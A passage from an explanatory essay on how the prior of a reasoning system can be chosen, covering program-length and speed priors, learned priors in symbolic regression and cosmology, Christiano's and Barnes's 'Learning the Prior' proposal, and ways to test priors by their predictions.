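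A model that scores 98.5% must usually find a rule that gives the same answer on the new grid as the human rule. It could still reach that answer through a rule that people would find strange, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the row of colours. Beger and colleagues compared only models from 2025, and repeating the comparison with the newer models would show whether their rules, as well as their answers, have become more like people's.

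## How should the prior of a reasoning system be chosen?

People who build a reasoning system can shape its prior through the language in which it states hypotheses, the examples it learns from and the judgements it imitates. Giving every hypothesis the same prior doesn't avoid the choice. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) point out that complicated formulas vastly outnumber simple ones, so equal priors put most of the probability on complicated formulas. They also show that software that only minimises squared error has an implicit prior. With 1,000 data points, it behaves as if each additional parameter made a formula's prior probability about 32 times as high.

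### When does the prior matter?

Enough data will outweigh any nonzero prior, because the evidence grows with the number of observations while the prior stays the same. Suppose a prior penalises the true hypothesis by 60 bits too much compared with a rival, so the odds against it start at about 10¹⁸ to 1. If each observation favours the true hypothesis by half a bit on average, 120 observations bring the odds back to even, and another 20 make them about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. A system that takes one reading a second would collect all 140 observations in less than two and a half minutes.

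But if the two hypotheses make the same predictions until 2050, no observation before then can change the odds. A system that has to act earlier must rely on its prior.

Rare events are almost as difficult, because most observations provide little evidence about them. Suppose a severe flood hits a town in 1% of years, and a rival theory predicts 0.5%. A year of records favours the true figure by only 0.0028 bits on average, so correcting a 60-bit error would take more than 21,000 years.

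Some fields have hardly any data. Most cosmologists think that the universe went through *inflation*, a very brief period of extremely rapid expansion, just after the Big Bang. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, notes that there are a great many theories of inflation but effectively only three measured numbers to test them with. In other cases, the hypotheses differ only about something nobody can observe. For example, a machine that already knows how Ann would behave in every situation can't learn what she wants by watching her for longer.

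Noise has a similar effect to a lack of data. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023) generated data from known formulas, added random errors and searched for the formula that gave the shortest total description. For one formula and 100 data points, the true formula always gave the shortest description when the errors were small. Other formulas began to give shorter ones when the standard deviation of the errors reached about 0.6, and above 2 the true formula almost never gave the shortest. Above about 3, most of the formulas found were trivial ones, such as a constant, which had the highest priors. The researchers conclude that no method can find the true formula in such data without additional information about it. A well-chosen prior is one way to supply that information.

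### Program length in a fixed language

The most direct method is to choose a small universal machine before seeing any data and use its Solomonoff prior, or a computable version in a more limited language. Desmond describes such a version for *symbolic regression*, in which a computer searches for a formula that fits data. His program writes out every formula of up to about ten symbols from a chosen list, fits each formula's adjustable numbers to the data and picks the formula with the shortest two-part code. A formula with k symbols of n different kinds takes k × log₂ n bits, plus the bits for its numbers.

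Within these limits, the search can't miss a formula. In a test with 100,000 points from a bell curve, it found the curve's formula in its simplest form. Only one of five other programs found the formula, and in a longer form.

The prior still depends on the list of operations. If the list includes the tangent, tan x has two symbols of two kinds and takes 2 bits. If it doesn't, the program has to be sin x / cos x, which has five symbols of four kinds and takes 10 bits. Leaving the tangent off the list therefore changes the prior odds by a factor of 256.

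Desmond and his colleagues used this method on 1,590 exploding stars to find a formula for how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Let x be the factor by which the expansion has stretched a star's light, so a larger x means an earlier time. General relativity leads to the Friedmann equation, which in its simplest form gives the square of the expansion rate as θ₀ + θ₁x³, where θ₀ and θ₁ are adjustable numbers. The method favoured θ₀xˣ over the Friedmann equation at odds of 136 to 1, and ranked another 35 formulas above that equation.

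Desmond doesn't conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. The two formulas are nearly identical over the range of the data, so the measure favours the shorter one. The result also comes from describing these stars in isolation. Physicists need general relativity anyway, for example to explain Mercury's orbit, and once a description includes the theory, the Friedmann equation adds few bits. Program length might well favour the Friedmann equation if the description covered all of physics, but nobody can do that calculation.

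### Charging for running time

A program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs, and a system with limited computing power might reasonably prefer hypotheses it can use. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds a charge for time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) }, over all programs p that print x

Here time(p) is the number of steps, so doubling the running time costs one bit. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same idea to define a *speed prior*. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that it gives each program a weight of 2^(−2 × length) / time, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant with the weight 2^(−length) / time, which follows Kt more closely. The three priors can disagree about which of two programs is better:

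| Prior | Program A: 20 bits, 2³⁰ steps | Program B: 35 bits, 2¹⁰ steps | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ | 32,768 : 1 for A |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ | 32 : 1 for B |
| Schmidhuber | 2⁻⁷⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1,024 : 1 for A |

Filan and colleagues prove that speed priors can still learn. Suppose a deterministic program produces the data efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Then the number of wrong predictions grows at most logarithmically with the number of predictions. For random sources, they prove a similar guarantee for their own variant but not for Schmidhuber's prior. Both speed priors are computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior, but they are far too slow to use. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant, and Filan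 and colleagues prove that no efficient method exists for either.

The charge is heavy for the slow programs in Christiano's argument, since simulating a universe for 2⁴⁰⁰ steps costs 400 bits.

The same penalty for running time can count against the true hypothesis, because the laws of physics don't seem to keep computation to a minimum. Suppose one program applies those laws to every galaxy and takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, while another simulates only the solar system in detail, fakes the light from everything else and takes 2²⁰⁰. The variant prior favours the second program unless faking the light takes more than 100 extra bits of instructions. The choice of machine can also matter more than it does without the penalty. If one machine needs t² steps to imitate t steps of another, the penalty doubles, so the difference between the machines is no longer a constant.

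### Hypotheses that no program can express

A prior over programs gives no weight to some hypotheses that people would take seriously. The computer engineer Wei Dai gives an example in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose an alien offers us a device that can decide whether any statement in a powerful logical language is true. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that truth for such a language can't be defined within the language itself. If the prior covers only hypotheses stated in that language, the alien's claim has no finite description in it and gets a probability of zero. Most people would give the claim a small positive probability and raise it if the device kept passing tests, but no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

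Dai argues that a richer language would not fix this, because every precisely defined prior P has the same problem. An example is the smallest whole number to which P gives a probability below some extremely small threshold. By definition, P gives this number almost no probability, though one might expect a number with such a short description to have a reasonable prior. A commenter objected that a description nobody can use to compute the number needn't count. Dai replied that we can't be sure physics is computable, and that some device might one day find the number and show it to us.

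The practical loss may be small. Another commenter considered a device that supposedly tells whether any program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do in general. A Solomonoff predictor can't represent the claim that the device is always right, but it can use the rule "if the device reports that a program never stops, expect it to keep running", because this rule is a simple computation on the device's answers. After enough successful tests, the predictor would rely on the device much as someone who believed the claim would.

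This works because the predictor receives the answers as data. It doesn't help if the system has to decide how much to pay for the device before testing it, or if it values the truth of the claim for its own sake. Dai asks whether a system that approximates the Solomonoff prior would do as well as any other we might build, even if it held beliefs we consider incorrect. The commenter's example suggests that it might do as well at prediction.

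### Human concepts as basic terms

Designers can also give a system a language in which human concepts such as "object", "cause" and "person" are basic terms. The prior then penalises only the complexity of combining these concepts into a hypothesis, K(h | c) in the earlier notation. CompressARC is a modest example, since its designers built in operations suited to the puzzles. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) describes a more specialised example, a prior over formulas, designed for studying adsorption, in which molecules stick to a surface.

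A larger vocabulary can make hypotheses take more bits to state, even when all its concepts are sensible. With eight basic terms, naming one takes 3 bits, so a five-term hypothesis takes 15. With 1,024 terms, naming one takes 10 bits, so a five-term hypothesis takes 50. New terms therefore help only if they shorten enough hypotheses to make up for the longer names, or if frequent terms have shorter names than rare ones.

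The essay *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* compares human concepts to an efficient code that lets people quickly retrieve what they often need. For example, a cook distinguishes a boning knife from a filleting knife, while most other people see kitchen knives. On this view, a music fan and a prisoner can reasonably have different priors about strangers, and each would want the other's prior if they changed places. According to the essay, evolution also gave people many social and linguistic concepts, which are probably very useful for dealing with other people but unreliable elsewhere.

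The main weakness of giving a system human concepts as basic terms is that they can make bad explanations as short as good ones. A system with "person" and "angry" as basic terms could predict an angry neighbour's behaviour with a short description, but "Thor was angry" would be an equally short explanation of a thunderstorm. Designers could restrict such concepts to hypotheses about people and animals. But they would then have to decide in advance where agents are a plausible explanation, which is often the question the system is supposed to answer.

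### Learning the prior from past hypotheses

Instead of choosing the concepts by hand, researchers can estimate a prior from hypotheses that people have already found useful. Roger Guimerà and colleagues did this for formulas in *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020). They counted the operations in 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia pages on scientific equations named after people, and gave each formula m the prior

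p(m) ∝ exp[ −Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²) ]

where nₒ is the number of times operation o appears in m, and the sum runs over all operations. They chose the numbers α and β so that formulas drawn from the prior use each operation about as often as the Wikipedia formulas do, and with about the same variation. The machine scientist then makes random changes to a formula and accepts or rejects each one according to the prior and the fit to the data.

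This prior doesn't depend on how the operations are combined. The formulas sin x₁ + sin x₂ and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) contain the same symbols, so they have the same prior probability, although physicists often add sines and hardly ever take the sine of a sine. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, therefore estimated how often each operation appears directly inside another. They used 161 equations, 120 from physics textbooks and the rest from Wikipedia. A combination that doesn't occur in these equations still gets some probability, based on how common its parts are.

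The table compares this method with the plain two-part code. For inflation, the formula gives the energy of the field that supposedly drove the expansion as a function of the field's strength φ. Desmond trained the prior on a catalogue of almost all published theories of inflation.

| Data | Best formula with plain description length | Best formula with a learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 exploding stars | θ₀xˣ | (2x² + 1)/θ₀ |
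| Three numbers about inflation | exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))) | θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) or θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ), depending on the list of operations |

With the learned prior, the xˣ formulas dropped out of the top four for the exploding stars, and the Friedmann equation rose to fourth, with the best formula favoured over it by only 5.6 to 1. The Friedmann equation wasn't among the 161 equations, so the prior must have favoured it for its resemblance to other physics. For inflation, Desmond considers the new formulas more reasonable and thinks they may have a basis in particle physics.

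The evidence for this improvement is weaker than it looks. The formulas seem better because they look more like physics, but the researchers trained the prior to favour that resemblance. Three numbers can't show whether the new inflation formulas are closer to the truth. Theorists also probably wrote some of the published theories with earlier measurements of the same quantities in mind. If so, a prior trained on those theories counts some of the evidence twice.

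The prior also reflects accidental features of its examples. Bartlett and colleagues found that it often gives a higher probability to dividing by an adjustable number than to multiplying by such a number, although the two forms describe the same curves. A different set of example equations might reverse this. They also mention a known fault of the method, which can give a high probability to an unseen combination just because both of its parts are common.

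*Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, warns that such a prior can keep a search from exploring new kinds of formula, even reasonable ones. For example, a system trained only on the physics of 1850 would have given the formulas of quantum mechanics a low prior. A low prior is less harmful than a prior of zero, because enough data can overcome it, but a search that tries the most probable formulas first may never reach a formula with a low prior.

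### Extending human judgement

Learning a prior from past formulas works only where people have written down many of them. For other questions, designers could ask people how plausible they find each hypothesis. This becomes difficult when the hypothesis has to summarise more data than anyone could read.

In 2020 Christiano proposed a way around this, called "Learning the Prior". The AI researcher Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Her example is a system that has to recognise dog breeds. In all the labelled pictures, the huskies stand on snow, but in the new pictures some stand on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky" fit the labelled pictures equally well. A neural network might choose the second rule, while people find the first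 far more plausible. The procedure uses their judgement as follows:

1. People compare possible sets of instructions for labelling pictures and report which seem more plausible. A model learns to predict these judgements, which serve as the prior.
2. People also judge how probable each label is for a picture if a given set of instructions is right. Another model learns to predict these judgements, which serve as the likelihood.
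3. A search finds the instructions with the highest combined score on all the labelled pictures.
4. People use those instructions to label some of the new pictures, and a final model learns to imitate them.

The models can process millions of pictures, but humans use their judgement to choose between rules that fit equally well. Barnes points out that if the instructions could describe a probability distribution over hypotheses, the result could match a full Bayesian update on all the data, starting from the human prior.

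Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The space of possible long texts is hard to search, and some knowledge may be almost impossible to put into words. People can describe a husky, but it is much less clear how they would write usable instructions for predicting the shape of a protein. She suggests replacing the text with a neural network whose parts have labels such as "detects dog ears". But the search could then label the part that detects snow as a husky detector, which would fit the old pictures just as well. People would have to notice that this part doesn't respond to ears, tails or fur. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later overview, also treats the idea as an instructive exercise and not a complete plan.

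The procedure is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because it searches for whatever scores highest on a model of human plausibility. A hard enough search may find instructions that are merely persuasive, or that exploit errors in the model. Barnes recommends collecting new human judgements on the instructions found and retraining the models during the search. This would correct errors in predicting human judgements, but not errors in the judgements themselves.

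### Several languages, or a learned one

If there is no good reason to prefer one language, a prior can average over several. Each language L gets a weight w(L), and the prior of a hypothesis is the weighted sum of its priors in all the languages. With 1,024 equally weighted languages, a hypothesis loses at most 10 bits compared with its prior in the language that gives it the highest one. By the earlier standard, 20 observations worth half a bit each would make up for this loss.

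Someone still has to choose the languages and their weights, and Müller's proof rules out one natural way to do so. If an ordinary language and one that treats "grue" as a basic term have equal weight, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are about equally probable. Averaging over languages protects a system against a language that gives the true hypothesis a very low prior, but it doesn't give the system a reason to prefer "green" to "grue".

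A system that works on many problems can learn which language suits them. In the comments on Dai's post, one reader notes that English favours hypotheses about agents, while Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells. He suggests that once Newton's mechanics, relativity and quantum theory all turn out to be short in a language with good mathematics, a system should raise the prior of other theories that are short in that language, whatever they predict. Another reader replies that this needs no new method, because the system can look for the shortest program that outputs all the known theories together with the new one. Anything the theories share then counts only once towards the program's length.

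Suppose ten theories take 300 bits each on a bare machine, or 3,000 in total. If a 200-bit library of mathematical operations shortens each theory to 50 bits, the total falls to 700, including the library. An eleventh theory that uses the library also takes 50 bits instead of 300. A system that started with the wrong language could recover much as it would from a wrong hypothesis. If a better language saves 5 bits per problem, it makes up for a 60-bit handicap after 12 problems.

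This would explain why the Friedmann equation should count as simple for a physicist, and the learned priors for formulas work in a similar way. But a language that suits the old problems may not suit a new kind of problem, just as concepts from social life don't suit explanations of lightning. Past problems also can't settle the choice between a language and a grue-like version of it that differs only in what it implies about the future, so that choice still depends on the starting language.

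### Human judgement or a formal measure?

The human errors that psychologists have measured are small in bits. Lombrozo's participants behaved as if they had multiplied the odds for the single disease by 3.7, which is about 2 bits. Even if those who chose it at odds of 290 to 1 against it meant their answer, they were wrong by only about 8 bits. When program length is the measure of simplicity, the choice of machine can shift a comparison by 200 bits or more. For questions like these, copying human judgement is probably safer than using program length on an arbitrary machine.

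But these experiments involved a few causes of familiar kinds, and participants had some idea how common such causes were. If Yudkowsky is right about Thor, someone who finds an angry god simpler than Maxwell's equations is wrong by far more than 200 bits. A formal measure is most useful for this sort of question, especially when one hypothesis contains the other, as intelligent falling contains the law of gravity.

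A designer can also combine a formal measure with a model of human judgement, for example by giving each half the weight in the prior. Every hypothesis then keeps at least half the prior probability it would get from the source that favours it more, a loss of at most one bit. If the formal measure gives hypothesis A a prior of 1 in 1,000 and B almost nothing, while the model of human judgement does the reverse, the combined prior makes them about equally likely. That seems right when there is no good reason to trust either source more, and it gives the system a reason to look for more data before doing anything it can't undo.

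Combining the two priors won't help where both make the same mistake. It also requires human judgements expressed as probabilities, and the probabilities people state can be inconsistent, as they were for pairs of diseases.

### Testing a prior by its predictions

Designers can test a prior on questions whose answers they have withheld from the system. For each question, the system receives only the early evidence and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its score is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the right answer, so lower is better. Designers can also check the system's *calibration*. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability should be right.

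In a field like the one described earlier, the shorter of two equally good hypotheses is right four times out of five. If it is always ten bits shorter, the Solomonoff prior scores 10 bits in total over five questions (lower is better), nearly all from its one mistake. A prior with odds of 4 to 1 scores 3.6 bits, and one with even odds scores 5. The Solomonoff prior is right to prefer the shorter hypothesis on these questions, but its preference is so strong that it does worse than a prior with no preference. Designers could weaken the preference by halving a hypothesis's weight for every five bits of length instead of every bit. That works for a limited list of hypotheses but not for all programs, because there are so many long programs that their weights would add up to infinity.

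Most published tests of this kind concern formulas. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from a straight line, and then from a constant, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four levels of noise. The Bayesian machine scientist generally identified the line, except when the noise was so high that a simpler formula predicted almost as well. It identified the constant every time. PySR, a popular program, never identified the constant, because it chooses the formula at which extra complexity brings the largest improvement in fit, and no formula is simpler than a constant. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a constant is one of the formulas the machine scientist's prior favours most.

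Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested predictions on new data. With 25 to 400 points, the formula with the shortest total description usually predicted nearly as well as the noise allowed. It did worse with few points and intermediate noise, near the level at which the true formula becomes impossible to identify. A neural network did equally well at high noise, but at low noise its errors stopped shrinking. However, in their main tests the researchers drew the true formulas from the same prior that the method used. Such tests show how well the method works when its prior is right, but not whether the prior is right about nature. They also tried a formula that didn't come from the prior, which is a better test, but they tried only one.

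Bartlett and colleagues compared plain description length with their learned prior on five standard test formulas that were not drawn from that prior. Description length usually did best. For example, it always recovered √x, while the learned prior often ranked x^θ higher because general powers were more common than square roots in its training equations. The learned prior did better on a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, a shape common in many areas of science, and needed fewer data points to find it. A prior learned from physics may therefore improve results in physics but worsen them somewhat in other fields.

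Artificial data are also useful for checking what a result means. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies accelerate more than the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute this to dark matter, but a rival theory, MOND, changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations. When Desmond and his colleagues searched for formulas that fit the galaxies, the best ones didn't behave as MOND requires at the lowest accelerations. But the same search on artificial data from a MOND formula gave the same kind of result, so the result can't be taken as evidence against MOND. The data were too limited and uncertain to outweigh the search's preference for short formulas.

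These tests cover only a few formulas, and none measures calibration over a large set of real scientific questions. *Are you sure?* notes that Bartlett and colleagues tested their prior only for choosing from a complete list of short formulas, and that the prior needs more experiments. A stricter test would train a prior on equations published before, say, 1950, and score it on early data for laws that scientists discovered later. Designers who try many priors would also need to set some questions aside for a final test, because otherwise they would probably pick a prior that scored well partly by luck.

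Such tests cannot directly check a prior on hypotheses that always make the same predictions. To test a prior about what people want, for example, researchers could use cases in which someone later explains or regrets a choice. But they would have to assume that a prior that does well in those cases also does well for people like Ann, whose behaviour fits several accounts of what she wants.
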